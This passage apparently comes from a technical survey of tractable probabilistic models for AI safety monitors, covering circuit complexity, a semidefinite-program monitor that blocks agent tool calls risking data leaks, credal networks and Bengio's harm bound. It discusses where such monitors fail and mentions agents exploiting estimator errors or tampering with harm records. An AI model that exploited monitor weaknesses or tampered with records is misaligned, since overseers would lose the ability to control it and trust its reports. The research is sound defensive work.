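The spanning-tree distribution needs such large circuits because circuits with non-negative weights cannot subtract, whereas a determinant relies on positive and negative products cancelling. *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* (De Colnet and Mengel, 2021) also considers circuits with negative constants whose output is never negative. These can be exponentially smaller, and most queries remain as fast. Deterministic circuits gain nothing from negative constants, because at most one child of each sum node is nonzero, so nothing can cancel.

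For circuits without subtraction, de Colnet and Mengel worked out how much each structural rule can increase circuit size. They replace every positive constant with 1, multiplication with "and", and addition with "or". This gives a logical circuit of the same size that is true for exactly the combinations with positive probability, so size gaps already proved for logical circuits also apply to these circuits. Requiring smoothness increases size by at most a polynomial factor, while requiring determinism can increase it exponentially, as *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) had also proved. De Colnet and Mengel further show that some functions need exponentially large circuits if structured decomposability is required, even when subtraction is allowed. None of these results depends on assuming P ≠ NP.

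### Easy marginals without a small circuit

Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, asked whether circuits with subtraction can represent every distribution whose marginals are easy to compute. Their circuits don't have to be decomposable, and intermediate nodes may raise variables to powers as long as the final polynomial doesn't. Such circuits can compute determinants, so they can represent the spanning-tree distribution.

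The answer is still no, assuming that some counting problems in #P have no polynomial-time algorithm, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP. The counterexample is a distribution that gives equal probability to every combination of values satisfying a set of parity constraints, each requiring an odd number of true values among two or four variables. Marginals are easy to compute because Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, counts the solutions. If *N* variables are unobserved and the constraints reduce to *k* independent, consistent equations, there are 2^(*N*−*k*) solutions.

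A program could also use a small circuit to compute something harder, the total probability of the combinations with exactly *k* true values. It replaces every input for "true" with a symbol *t* and evaluates the circuit using polynomials in *t*. The coefficient of *t*^*k* is that probability. In a three-variable example from the paper, with the first variable observed to be false, the result is 0.05 + 0.16*t* + 0.04*t*², so the probability that the first variable is false and exactly one of the others is true is 0.16. Broadrick and colleagues prove that computing this probability is #P-hard for the parity distribution, so under their assumption, no program can build small circuits for that distribution in polynomial time.

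They also prove a result in favour of circuits for ambiguous evidence, such as the camera image in the previous section. The result assumes an idealised computer that performs each exact arithmetic operation on real numbers in a single step. If this computer can handle arbitrary ambiguous evidence about a distribution in polynomial time, that distribution has a small circuit. In this idealised setting, a monitor that has to accept ambiguous readings therefore loses at most a polynomial factor by using a circuit.

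### What the VP ≠ VNP proofs establish

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI published computer-checked proofs that circuits cannot compute sums over general models in polynomially many operations, even if they use subtraction and follow no structural rules. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported in December that the proofs settle a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979.

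The proofs concern the permanent of a square table of numbers. Suppose a monitor tracks *n* vehicles and receives *n* radar echoes without knowing which echo belongs to which vehicle. The entry in row *i* and column *j* measures how well echo *j* fits vehicle *i*. Each way of matching echoes to vehicles has a weight, the product of its *n* entries, and the permanent is the sum of these weights. With entries 0.9 and 0.2 for the first vehicle and 0.3 and 0.8 for the second, the permanent is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The matching that pairs echo 1 with vehicle 1 and echo 2 with vehicle 2 therefore has probability 0.72 / 0.78, or about 92%. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, which makes it easy to compute for large tables.

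Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) defines both classes. VP contains the families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains the sums of such polynomials over all 0/1 assignments to some of their variables. A marginal of a Bayesian network is a sum of this kind. Valiant showed that the permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP, so proving that it lies outside VP separates the two classes.

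Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an *n* × *n* table needs circuits of size at least

2^Ω((log *n*)^(4/3)).

OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ, the approximate size of the best known circuits. They are still a large advance. The strongest earlier bound for an explicit polynomial of moderate degree in *t* variables was on the order of *t* log *t* operations (*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, 2026).

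The matching problem is easy to write as a Bayesian network. Each vehicle has a variable that identifies its echo, and a chain of "and" nodes checks that no two vehicles have the same one. The probability that the last node is true is the permanent of the table of echo probabilities. So no compiler can give every network a polynomial-size circuit that computes the probability of the evidence from the table entries. This result needs no unproved assumption, and it holds however long the compiler runs and whatever structure the circuit has. For circuits without subtraction, which include ordinary probabilistic circuits, Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved a stronger, exponential bound for the permanent in 1982.

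The proofs establish only that algebraic circuits can't compute the permanent in polynomial time, although Quanta Magazine summarises them as showing that no one can. An ordinary program can also inspect the digits of a number and branch on the result. Computational Complexity notes that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than such programs, so the proofs don't settle P versus NP. The proofs also treat the table entries as inputs, so a network with fixed tables may still have a smaller circuit. The proofs don't rule out approximation either. Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the permanent of any table without negative entries.

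The bound places no practical limit on circuits for small *n*. If the constant hidden by Ω were 1, the bound would exceed *n*², the number of table entries, only for *n* above 256. At a billion operations per second, the best known circuits take about one millisecond for 20 vehicles and about one second for 30.

### Queries that stay hard on a small circuit

Some queries can be intractable even on a small circuit. The previous section's shortcut for the most probable explanation fails without determinism, and the three-clause formula from the second section shows why no other fast method can replace it. For each clause, a small circuit can give equal probability to the six assignments that satisfy it, and a sum node can then average the three circuits. An assignment has probability 1/6 if it satisfies all three clauses and 1/9 if it satisfies only two. Finding the most probable assignment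 therefore means satisfying as many clauses as possible, which is NP-hard in general. If every clause has three variables, even finding an assignment guaranteed to have at least 90% of the highest probability is NP-hard, by Håstad's result.

Marginal MAP finds the most likely values of some variables after summing out the others. A monitor might use it to find the most likely combination of faults after summing out the weather. The answer can differ from the most probable explanation. In the fog example, suppose pedestrians are present 10% of the time instead of 5%, the detector is silent, and visibility is low. The most probable explanation is then clear air with no pedestrian. But if the program sums out the pedestrian variable, fog is slightly more likely than clear air.

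Determinism doesn't make marginal MAP easy. Adding a variable that records the clause selected at the sum node makes the averaged circuit above deterministic, because at most one child of that node is then nonzero. Summing out the new variable restores the original average, so finding the best assignment to the remaining variables is as hard as before. Park and Darwiche proved that marginal MAP is NP-hard even for polytrees. If only a few variables need values, a monitor can try every combination. For ten possible faults, this takes 1,024 evaluations of the circuit.

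Some conditions on continuous variables are also difficult. Martens and Medabalimi point out that one evaluation of the circuit gives the probability of a region only if the region specifies a separate range for each variable. This covers "distance below 20 metres and speed above 15 metres per second" but not "less than two seconds from the obstacle", which compares distance with twice the speed. Computing the probability of a region of the second kind is intractable in general. Designers can avoid the problem by adding a true-or-false variable for the condition before learning the circuit.

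### How well learned circuits fit data

A learned circuit can be fast and still model its data poorly, most clearly when the data are images. In 2023, Xuejie Liu and colleagues trained circuits on ImageNet32, a collection of photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. On the usual measure, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value, the circuits scored 4.06 and a strong diffusion model scored 3.72, where lower is better. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the diffusion model typically gives an image a probability about 2¹⁰⁴⁴ times as high. On tabular data, the gap between circuits and diffusion models can disappear, as the previous section's TabPC result shows.

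Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, explain that as a circuit grows by adding mixture components, training becomes harder, many parameters become redundant, and the fit stops improving. One remedy is distillation, which Liu and colleagues used in the ImageNet32 experiments. A more expressive neural network first extracts structure from the training data, such as groups of similar examples. The circuit then learns hidden variables that reproduce this structure.

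### Geometric routing and how to keep it tractable

Sidheekh and Natarajan attribute part of the gap to sum nodes using the same weights for every input. Traffic on a motorway follows different patterns from traffic at a crossing, so a model might fit better if it used different components for different kinds of input. Their design places centre points in the input space and sends each input to the component with the nearest centre. This divides the space into regions called Voronoi cells.

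Voronoi cells make marginals hard to compute because the program has to integrate each component over its own cell, and the boundaries of the cells are usually slanted. Suppose *x* and *y* are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the cells have centres at (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The boundary between the cells is the line *x* = *y*. The first cell contains the points where *x* is greater than *y*, so the allowed range of *x* depends on *y*, and the integral doesn't split into one factor for each variable. In higher dimensions, integrating over such cells is #P-hard. A single sum node with this kind of routing is enough to make the method fail, even if all its components treat the variables as independent.

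The first of the paper's two remedies computes guaranteed bounds. For each cell, the program finds one box inside it and another that contains it, both with sides parallel to the axes. Integrals over such boxes do split into one factor per variable. In the example, the inner box covers a quarter of the square and the outer box covers all of it, so the program can establish only that the first cell's probability, which is exactly 0.5, lies between 0.25 and 1. It then passes these bounds up through the circuit.

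The second remedy restores exact answers by restricting the shape of the regions. Wherever a product node splits the variables into two groups, each region must combine a region for the first group with a region for the second. The program can then check each group separately, and the integral splits in the same way as the product node. Sidheekh and Natarajan call circuits with this restriction Hierarchical Factorized Voronoi circuits. Boundaries can still be slanted within a group, but not across groups. In the two-variable example, with *x* and *y* in separate groups, every region must be a rectangle, and approximating the diagonal would take many rectangles.

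Assigning inputs to cells also complicates training, because the assignment changes abruptly at cell boundaries and gradient methods need smooth changes. The program therefore starts with gradual transitions between cells and sharpens them as training proceeds. At runtime it uses the sharp boundaries, so the exactness guarantee holds. The paper presents its experiments as a proof of concept.

### Other models that give exact answers

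The simplest alternative is a plain Chow–Liu tree, without the hidden variables used in the previous section's design. For the fog example, it would link visibility to fog, fog to the detector, and the detector to the pedestrian. Visibility then has no effect on the risk once the detector's reading is known. When the detector is silent, the tree gives a risk of 0.31% whatever the visibility, so the monitor misses the alarm at the 1% threshold. A learned network with treewidth 2 can represent the fog example exactly, but finding the best-fitting network is NP-hard when the permitted treewidth is 2 or more.

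In a linear-Gaussian model, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise. Exact inference only requires solving linear equations, so a high treewidth is not an obstacle. A model with 100 variables takes about a million operations, or one millisecond. But every conditional distribution has a single peak. If a pedestrian ahead will step either left or right, the model assigns the highest probability density to the middle, where the pedestrian is least likely to be. Adding discrete variables for such choices makes inference hard again, as in the hybrid networks described earlier.

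Tensor networks, which come from quantum physics, represent a large table as a product of small ones. In the simplest kind, the variables form a chain, and each value of a variable has an *r* × *r* matrix. Some versions allow negative entries and square the result to get a probability. The matrices must be large if the two halves of the chain depend strongly on each other. For example, if 20 binary variables in the first half each equal a partner in the second, *r* must be about a million in versions without squaring. Tensor networks arranged in a grid can describe richer dependence, but computing exact sums over them is #P-hard.

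A determinantal point process (DPP) is a distribution over subsets of a set of items, with probabilities given by determinants of parts of a table *K*. In the usual version, *K* is symmetric, and the probability that items *i* and *j* are both present is *K*_*ii* × *K*_*jj* − *K*_*ij*². If each item has probability 0.5 and *K*_*ij* is 0.3, both are present with probability 0.16, instead of the 0.25 that independence would give. This kind of DPP can represent the spanning-tree distribution compactly, but it cannot make two items more likely to occur together than if they were independent, so it is unsuitable for faults with a shared cause, such as a power failure that disables both camera and brakes. Broadrick and colleagues show that circuits with subtraction cover DPPs, Chow–Liu trees and networks of bounded treewidth.

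Normalizing flows and autoregressive models are neural networks that usually fit complex data better than circuits do, but they support fewer exact queries. A normalizing flow transforms a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into a complicated one through a series of reversible steps. It gives the exact density of a complete observation but has no general fast way to sum out a missing variable.

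An autoregressive model, such as a language model, predicts each variable from those before it in a fixed order. If the order puts all the sensor readings first and the harmful event last, the model answers a monitor's main query directly. But if ten binary sensors fail, the monitor has to add up the results for all 1,024 possible sets of missing readings.

The table compares these models for *n* variables with *d* values each. It lists the approximate number of operations for one query or, in some entries, the number of passes through a neural network.

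| Model | What it answers exactly | Cost | What it cannot represent compactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow–Liu tree | marginals, conditionals, most probable explanation | *n* × *d*² | a variable that depends jointly on two others |
| Learned network of treewidth *w* | marginals, conditionals, most probable explanation | *n* × *d*^(*w*+1) | direct dependence among more than *w* + 1 variables |
| Linear-Gaussian model | marginals, conditionals, most probable explanation | *n*³ | several peaks, discrete faults |
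| Chain tensor network, squared | marginals, conditionals | *n* × *d* × *r*³ | strong dependence between distant parts of the chain |
| DPP with a symmetric table | probability that given items are present or absent | *n*³ | items that make each other more likely |
| Normalizing flow | density of a complete observation | one pass | discrete variables, fully separate clusters |
| Autoregressive model | probability of a complete combination, next variable given all earlier ones | up to *n* passes | distributions whose next-variable probabilities are hard to compute |

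### Pairing a neural network with a tractable model

Hybrid designs use a neural network for complex inputs and a tractable model for the quantities that need exact answers. In one design, the network sets a circuit's weights from an image. Sidheekh and Natarajan explain that inference is then tractable for the circuit's variables but not for the network's inputs. If the camera fails, the program can't sum over all the images the camera might have recorded. Other designs let the weights depend on variables inside the circuit. They represent more distributions compactly, but give fast marginals only for sets of variables consistent with a fixed order, a restriction similar to that of autoregressive models.

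Normalizing flows can also be part of a circuit without breaking its guarantees, as long as their reversible steps do not mix variables that a product node keeps separate. The same condition makes Voronoi regions tractable.

Another kind of hybrid uses a small tractable model to steer a large neural one. Broadrick and colleagues cite several recent examples. In one, from 2023, Honghua Zhang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model on text from a language model. A language model can easily compute the probability of the next word, but not the probability that the rest of the text will satisfy a given condition. The hidden Markov model can compute the second exactly for its own distribution. At each step, the program multiplies the two probabilities for every possible next word and rescales the results.

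The same calculation could apply to a software agent that must not delete a certain file. Suppose the language model gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B a probability of 0.3. The small model computes that the agent will go on to respect the rule with probability 0.2 after A and 0.9 after B. The products are 0.14 and 0.27, which become about 34% for A and 66% for B when rescaled to sum to 1. The 0.2 and 0.9 are exact for the small model but only estimates of how the agent will behave.

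## Upper bounds on risk in place of exact probabilities

A monitor that only compares the risk with a threshold can use a sound upper bound, a number guaranteed to be at least as large as the exact risk under the model. If the bound is below the threshold, so is the exact risk, and the monitor allows the action. If the bound is above the threshold, the monitor blocks the action, sometimes needlessly, because the exact risk may still be below the threshold.

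In the fog example, the risk when the detector is silent is 2.17% in fog and 0.11% in clear air. Whatever the visibility sensor reads, the risk is a weighted average of the two, so 2.17% is a sound upper bound. If the risk threshold is 3%, the car can carry on without consulting the sensor. If the threshold is 2%, the bound makes the car slow down in low visibility, even though the true risk is only 1.13%.

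An upper bound of 100% is always sound but uninformative, so the difficulty is making the bound tight. No fast method can do this for every network unless P = NP, as the earlier network with a logical formula and a very rare coin shows. The conditional risk in that network is either 0 or above 99.9%, depending on whether the formula has a solution, so a fast method whose sound bounds were always within 99 percentage points of the true risk could solve satisfiability. A fast method can still be sound on every network, but its bounds will be nearly useless on some of them.

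### Bounding the risk of a data leak

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, uses upper bounds to monitor software agents that run commands and send files. The monitor intercepts each tool call, which is an agent's request to run a command or contact another system, and works out its consequences. If the upper bound on the probability of breaking a security policy is too high, the monitor blocks the call and sends the agent the reason.

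Existing monitors of this kind turn each uncertain fact into a yes or no. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% probability of containing company secrets and another message 25%. With a cutoff of 50%, the monitor treats both as harmless and lets the agent send their contents to an outside service. But the probability that at least one contains secrets is about 59% if the two are independent, and can be as high as 70% if they are not.

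In the paper's main example, an employee asks an agent to redact sensitive data from one file, combine the result with a second file, and send everything to an outside company. The monitor translates the commands into rules in Datalog, a language for stating which facts follow from which. These rules produce a derivation graph, which resembles a fault tree. In this graph, the redacted copy is sensitive if the original was sensitive and redaction failed, and the combined file is sensitive if either of its parts is.

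| Fact | Probability if inputs are independent | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| First file is sensitive | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Redaction fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second file is sensitive | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Redacted copy is still sensitive | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Combined file is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

The leak probability is 27.2% if the events are independent, but it can reach 30.0% if redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not. A company that blocks transfers with a leak probability of 30% or more would allow this one if it assumed independence. Correlation can also lower the probability to 20%, if redaction fails only when the second file is sensitive.

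The gap can be much larger. Suppose an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on a file, and each run has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance that both runs fail would be 1%. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true figure may be close to 10%.

### From 2ⁿ variables to pairs of facts

The worst case over all correlations is the solution to a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The program has one variable for each combination of true and false facts, equal to that combination's probability. The constraints give probability zero to combinations that break a rule, keep the probability of each input fact within its known range, and make the total equal 1. The sum to be maximised is the total probability of the combinations in which the file leaks.

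A graph with *n* facts has 2ⁿ variables. The file-sharing example has six facts, counting the final copy of the combined file, so it has 64 variables. A graph with 30 facts would have about a billion.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace this with a semidefinite program that keeps only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. For *n* facts, these numbers form a symmetric table with (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 distinct entries, or 496 for 30 facts. Pairs are enough to express the rules because the monitor can rewrite any derivation graph so that each fact follows from at most two others. The probability of a conclusion is then the table entry for the pair if the rule is an AND, or the sum of the two facts' individual probabilities minus that entry if the rule is an OR.

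The table must also be positive semidefinite. This means that for any weighted sum of the facts (each counted as 0 or 1) plus a constant, the average of its square, computed from the table, is not negative. Every real distribution meets this condition because squares are never negative.

The semidefinite program's bound is sound because each distribution that the linear program allows gives a table that the semidefinite program also allows, with the same leak probability. The semidefinite program maximises over all these tables and possibly others, so its maximum cannot be smaller than the linear program's.

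Allowing extra tables, which don't match any probability distribution, makes the upper bound loose. Among three fair coins, at least two always show the same face, so at most two of the three pairs can differ at once. The pairs therefore can't all differ more than two thirds of the time. But a positive semidefinite table can have every pair differing 75% of the time, which is impossible for any distribution.

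The tightness of the bound depends on the other constraints. Those listed in the paper do not require the joint probability of two facts to lie between zero and the smaller of their separate probabilities. With only the listed constraints, the maximum for the file-sharing example is about 50%. Adding this requirement for every pair of facts lowers the maximum to 30% and keeps the program small. The high precision in the experiments suggests that the tested program was tighter than the printed one.

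Engineers can lower the bound by declaring that certain facts are independent, or positively or negatively correlated. These declarations relate the probability that two facts are both true to the product of their individual probabilities. Because both of those probabilities are unknown, a semidefinite program can't express their product, so the method replaces it with linear upper and lower limits that keep the bound valid.

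### Precision, recall and latency

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the InterCode benchmark and 377 agent runs from ATBench, a collection of agent safety tests. The InterCode sequences contained no data transfers, so the researchers added one to the end of each. They also used six programs that check cryptographic software for leaks through shared processor registers. Every solver had a 15-second time limit.

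For the agent benchmarks, the correct answer was the exact worst case from the linear program. Computing it was feasible only for graphs with at most 12 input facts and rules combined, so the researchers excluded larger ones. Precision is the share of blocked actions whose exact worst-case risk was above the threshold. Recall is the share of actions above the threshold that the monitor blocked. With a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

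| Method | InterCode precision | InterCode recall | ATBench precision | ATBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Praline | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sampling, assuming independence | 1.000 | 0.702 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Yes-or-no facts | 1.000 | 0.702 | 1.000 | 0.950 |

Praline, a 2025 program, also computes sound bounds and then tightens them with repeated calls to a solver. It lost precision when it ran out of time and used its first, looser bound. At the other two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.8, the semidefinite program again had perfect recall, and its lowest precision was 0.983.

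The perfect recall confirms the theorem but is little evidence about actual leaks, because the test compared each method with the worst case rather than with what happened to the data. Sampling missed 30% of the InterCode cases by this standard. If the facts had been independent, sampling's estimates would have been right and many of the extra blocks unnecessary.

Assuming independence can also overestimate the risk. When two files each have a 20% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 36% if they are independent but 20% if they contain the same data. In a second experiment, the researchers declared all the input files in each InterCode task positively correlated. With a threshold of 0.2, the precision of sampling fell to 0.606, while the semidefinite program, which could use this information, had a precision of 0.982.

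The average times were:

| Benchmark | Semidefinite program | Praline |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode | 221 ms | 1,015 ms |
| ATBench | 303 ms | 7,227 ms |
| Cryptographic software | 1,927 ms | 330 ms |

A 0.3-second delay before an agent sends a file is tolerable, though it is six times a 50 ms latency budget. The two agent benchmarks also contained only small graphs. The cryptographic programs had larger graphs and more correlation constraints, and on them the semidefinite program took almost two seconds and was slower than Praline.

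The theorem concerns the exact maximum, but the solver in these tests approaches it step by step, so stopping early can give an answer that is too low. Every semidefinite program has a companion minimisation problem, called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives an upper bound on the maximum. A monitor that runs out of time should therefore report the value of a valid dual solution, or block the action if it has none.

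### Where the bound stops being useful

The agent tests used randomly generated probabilities for the classifiers and the redaction tool, so they do not show how the monitor would perform with real ones. For real tools, Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the failure rate from test data. A tool with no failures in 100 trials would get a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence. If a policy depends on several such limits, engineers have to calculate each one at a higher confidence level, as with repeated checks of a sampled risk.

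On long runs, the upper bound on risk rises towards 100%. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the bound reaches 100%, because the files could be correlated so that exactly one is always sensitive. If the files were independent, the chance that at least one was sensitive would be 63%. A tighter relaxation would not lower the bound, because 100% is the exact worst case. Only better information about the files or their correlations can lower it.

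The method also assumes that an attacker cannot influence how often the tools fail, which would be false if someone could write text designed to fool the classifier. It needs a rule describing the effects of every command. Such a rule is easy to write for copying a file, but agents often write and run their own scripts, whose effects nobody has modelled in advance.

### Credal networks: intervals in place of exact probabilities

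Engineers may trust a Bayesian network's independence assumptions but be unsure of the probabilities in its tables. *30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021) gives an example of uncertain probabilities from 1951, when American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When asked what this meant, they could agree only on a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

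A credal network keeps the graph of a Bayesian network but replaces each exact distribution with a set of possible ones, called a credal set. For a variable with two values, the credal set is an interval of probabilities. The answer to a query is also an interval, and a conservative monitor compares the upper end of that interval with the threshold.

Suppose the detector in the fog example misses between 30% and 50% of pedestrians in fog, and a pedestrian is ahead between 4% and 6% of the time. When the detector is silent and visibility is low, the risk ranges from 0.68%, with both numbers at their lower ends, to 1.68%, with both at their upper ends. The upper bound exceeds a threshold of 1%, so the car slows down.

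An observation can widen the interval of possible risks. Cozman and Mauá (2020), in *Credal Networks*, use the puzzle of three prisoners, exactly one of whom will be executed, each with equal probability. A guard tells the first prisoner that the second will go free. If the guard chooses at random which prisoner to name when both of the others will go free, the first prisoner's risk stays at 1/3. If nobody knows how the guard chooses, the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. A sensor that reports only some of what it detects, by an unknown rule, creates the same problem for a monitor.

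The highest risk always occurs at some combination of extreme points, which for binary variables are the ends of the intervals. A program can therefore try every combination, but 30 intervals have about a billion combinations. Cozman and Mauá state that the threshold question for general credal networks is NP^PP-complete. A program could solve problems in this class by guessing a solution, here one extreme point for each table entry, and then answering a PP-complete question to check it. Marginal MAP on Bayesian networks has the same complexity.

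Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2014) prove in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* that the query is NP-hard even on a tree where one variable has three values and all the others have two. Inference in an ordinary Bayesian network with that graph takes polynomial time. The hardness result assumes strong independence, meaning that the graph's independence assumptions hold exactly for each extreme distribution in the set. Queries on trees take polynomial time under a weaker condition, epistemic irrelevance, which requires that observing one variable leave the set of possible distributions for another unchanged.

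Some useful cases are easy under strong independence too. Inference in polytrees with only binary variables takes polynomial time, as does predicting the next state of a hidden Markov model with intervals for its probabilities. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) considers binary networks made of pieces joined in a polytree, where every piece that contains loops has exact probabilities. Queries on these networks are about as hard as on a Bayesian network with the same graph, so an engineer who is unsure of a few numbers can try to keep them out of the densely connected parts of the model.

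### Plausible and pessimistic theories

A monitor may be uncertain about the whole model, including its graph. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a monitor that has many candidate models, called theories, and doesn't know which is true. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, the monitor updates this to a posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under that theory.

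Averaging the theories' predictions can hide a danger that only a minority of them predict. Using the most pessimistic theory would be safe but would block almost every action, since some theory usually predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for theories that are both pessimistic and plausible.

If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the monitor can choose the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's posterior is then no higher than the true theory's, but its product is at least as large, so the probability of harm it predicts must be at least the true probability. The theorem gives no bound on how much data is needed.

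An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior. The monitor can therefore keep a set of theories that probably always contains the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is always an upper bound on the true risk.

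For example, suppose theories A, B and C have posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and predict harm from an action with probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 40%. The average prediction is 1.05%, while the bound depends heavily on α:

| α | Theories kept | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | A and B | 2% |
| 0.01 | A, B and C | 40% |

If the three theories had equal priors, a 95% confidence guarantee would require α below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The monitor would then have to keep C and use the 40% bound. With more theories, each prior is smaller and α must be smaller too, so the monitor keeps theories that are less plausible.

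The paper's experiment is a game in which an agent takes up to 25 turns, choosing one of ten actions each time. The average reward of each action depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 possible theories. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the game "explodes" and ends, so high reward conflicts with safety. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each of several monitors.

The experiment shows a tradeoff between preventing explosions and earning reward. The monitor rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward, but it rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed much like a monitor that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment shows no clear advantage over averaging.

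A separate test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk when the agent chose actions at random and none were blocked. For large α, the bound was high enough more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for fairly safe actions. When an action's true risk of causing an explosion was 50%, the bound was usually too low. A monitor can therefore succeed often overall while failing on the actions that matter most.

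### The cost of searching for the worst theory

A program can check all 1,024 theories for each action when there are ten hidden values. With 60, there would be more than a billion billion theories, and calculating the harm each one predicts might itself require solving a hard inference problem. Bengio and colleagues list the runtime search for a cautious theory as an open problem and suggest training a neural network to propose suitable theories, an approach called amortized inference.

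An incomplete search that misses the most pessimistic plausible theory reports a maximum that is too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. The semidefinite program avoids this by maximising over too many possibilities instead of too few. Similarly, in credal networks, trying only some combinations of endpoints can underestimate the highest risk, while a relaxation can only overestimate it. No comparable relaxation is known for the broad classes of theories that Bengio and colleagues consider.

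Errors in the neural network would also break the guarantee, and an agent might learn to exploit them. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the estimates can converge to the correct posteriors as computing power increases, without unlimited data. This is a reason to expect the estimates to improve over time, but real-time monitoring requires knowing how large the error is at the deadline.

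### Objections to the harm bound

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates and to have a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique published online, argues that nobody can check this condition independently. It describes confirming that the candidates include an adequate model of the world as a restatement of the safety problem that the bound was meant to solve. It also notes that the proofs cover only countable sets of theories, which excludes models whose parameters can take any real value.

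Bengio and colleagues state both conditions. They add that if the true theory is missing, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth when the data are independent. But these theories may underestimate the harm. In one of their examples, a coin is fair, but the only two theories with a positive prior put the probability of heads at 60% and 40%. Both are equally close to the truth, and the posterior swings between them forever. If heads means harm, the true risk is 50%, yet the bound drops to 40% whenever the 60% theory is dropped as too implausible.

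In an Alignment Forum post about the paper, co-author Matt MacDermott raises another objection and agrees with it, namely that the paper takes the posteriors and harm probabilities as given when computing them is the hard part. He describes the aim as a safety case that includes proofs, which is less ambitious than a formal proof of safety.

The bound helps when more data cannot show which of two theories is true. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. The two fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, but an agent could exploit the difference by tampering with the records. With a small enough α, the monitor probably keeps both theories and uses the higher of their predictions, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

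### Guaranteed safe AI

Both approaches belong to a broader proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components: a world model of the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against the other two. In the file-sharing example, the world model consists of the rules and probabilities for the tools, the safety specification is the policy against leaks, and the verifier is the semidefinite program.

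Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and the semidefinite program reaches it relative to its model. The harm bound would come close to level 9 if a program could compute it exactly, though it holds only with probability 1 − δ. If a neural network estimated the bound instead, and its estimates converged as computing power grew, the bound would be nearer to level 6, which covers methods that are guaranteed to be right only in the limit.

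One objection to the proposal is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most 0.1% at each step, a plan that is safe under the model is still safe in reality with probability at least 90% over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound falls to about 37%. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible, and that every approach to safety depends on some assumptions about the world.

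These replies address whether an accurate model can exist, but a verifier also has to query the model in time. An accurate model of a busy street or a company's computer network may have a treewidth far too high for exact inference. The proposal allows for this by accepting world models that deliberately overestimate the possible effects of an action. Engineers could then use a simpler, faster model if they can show that its risk estimate is never lower than the detailed model's.

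## Speeds measured on vehicles, drones and small processors

How simple a monitor's model must be depends on how quickly the monitor must produce a result. Engineers can derive this latency budget by starting from the last moment at which an action still prevents harm and subtracting every other delay.

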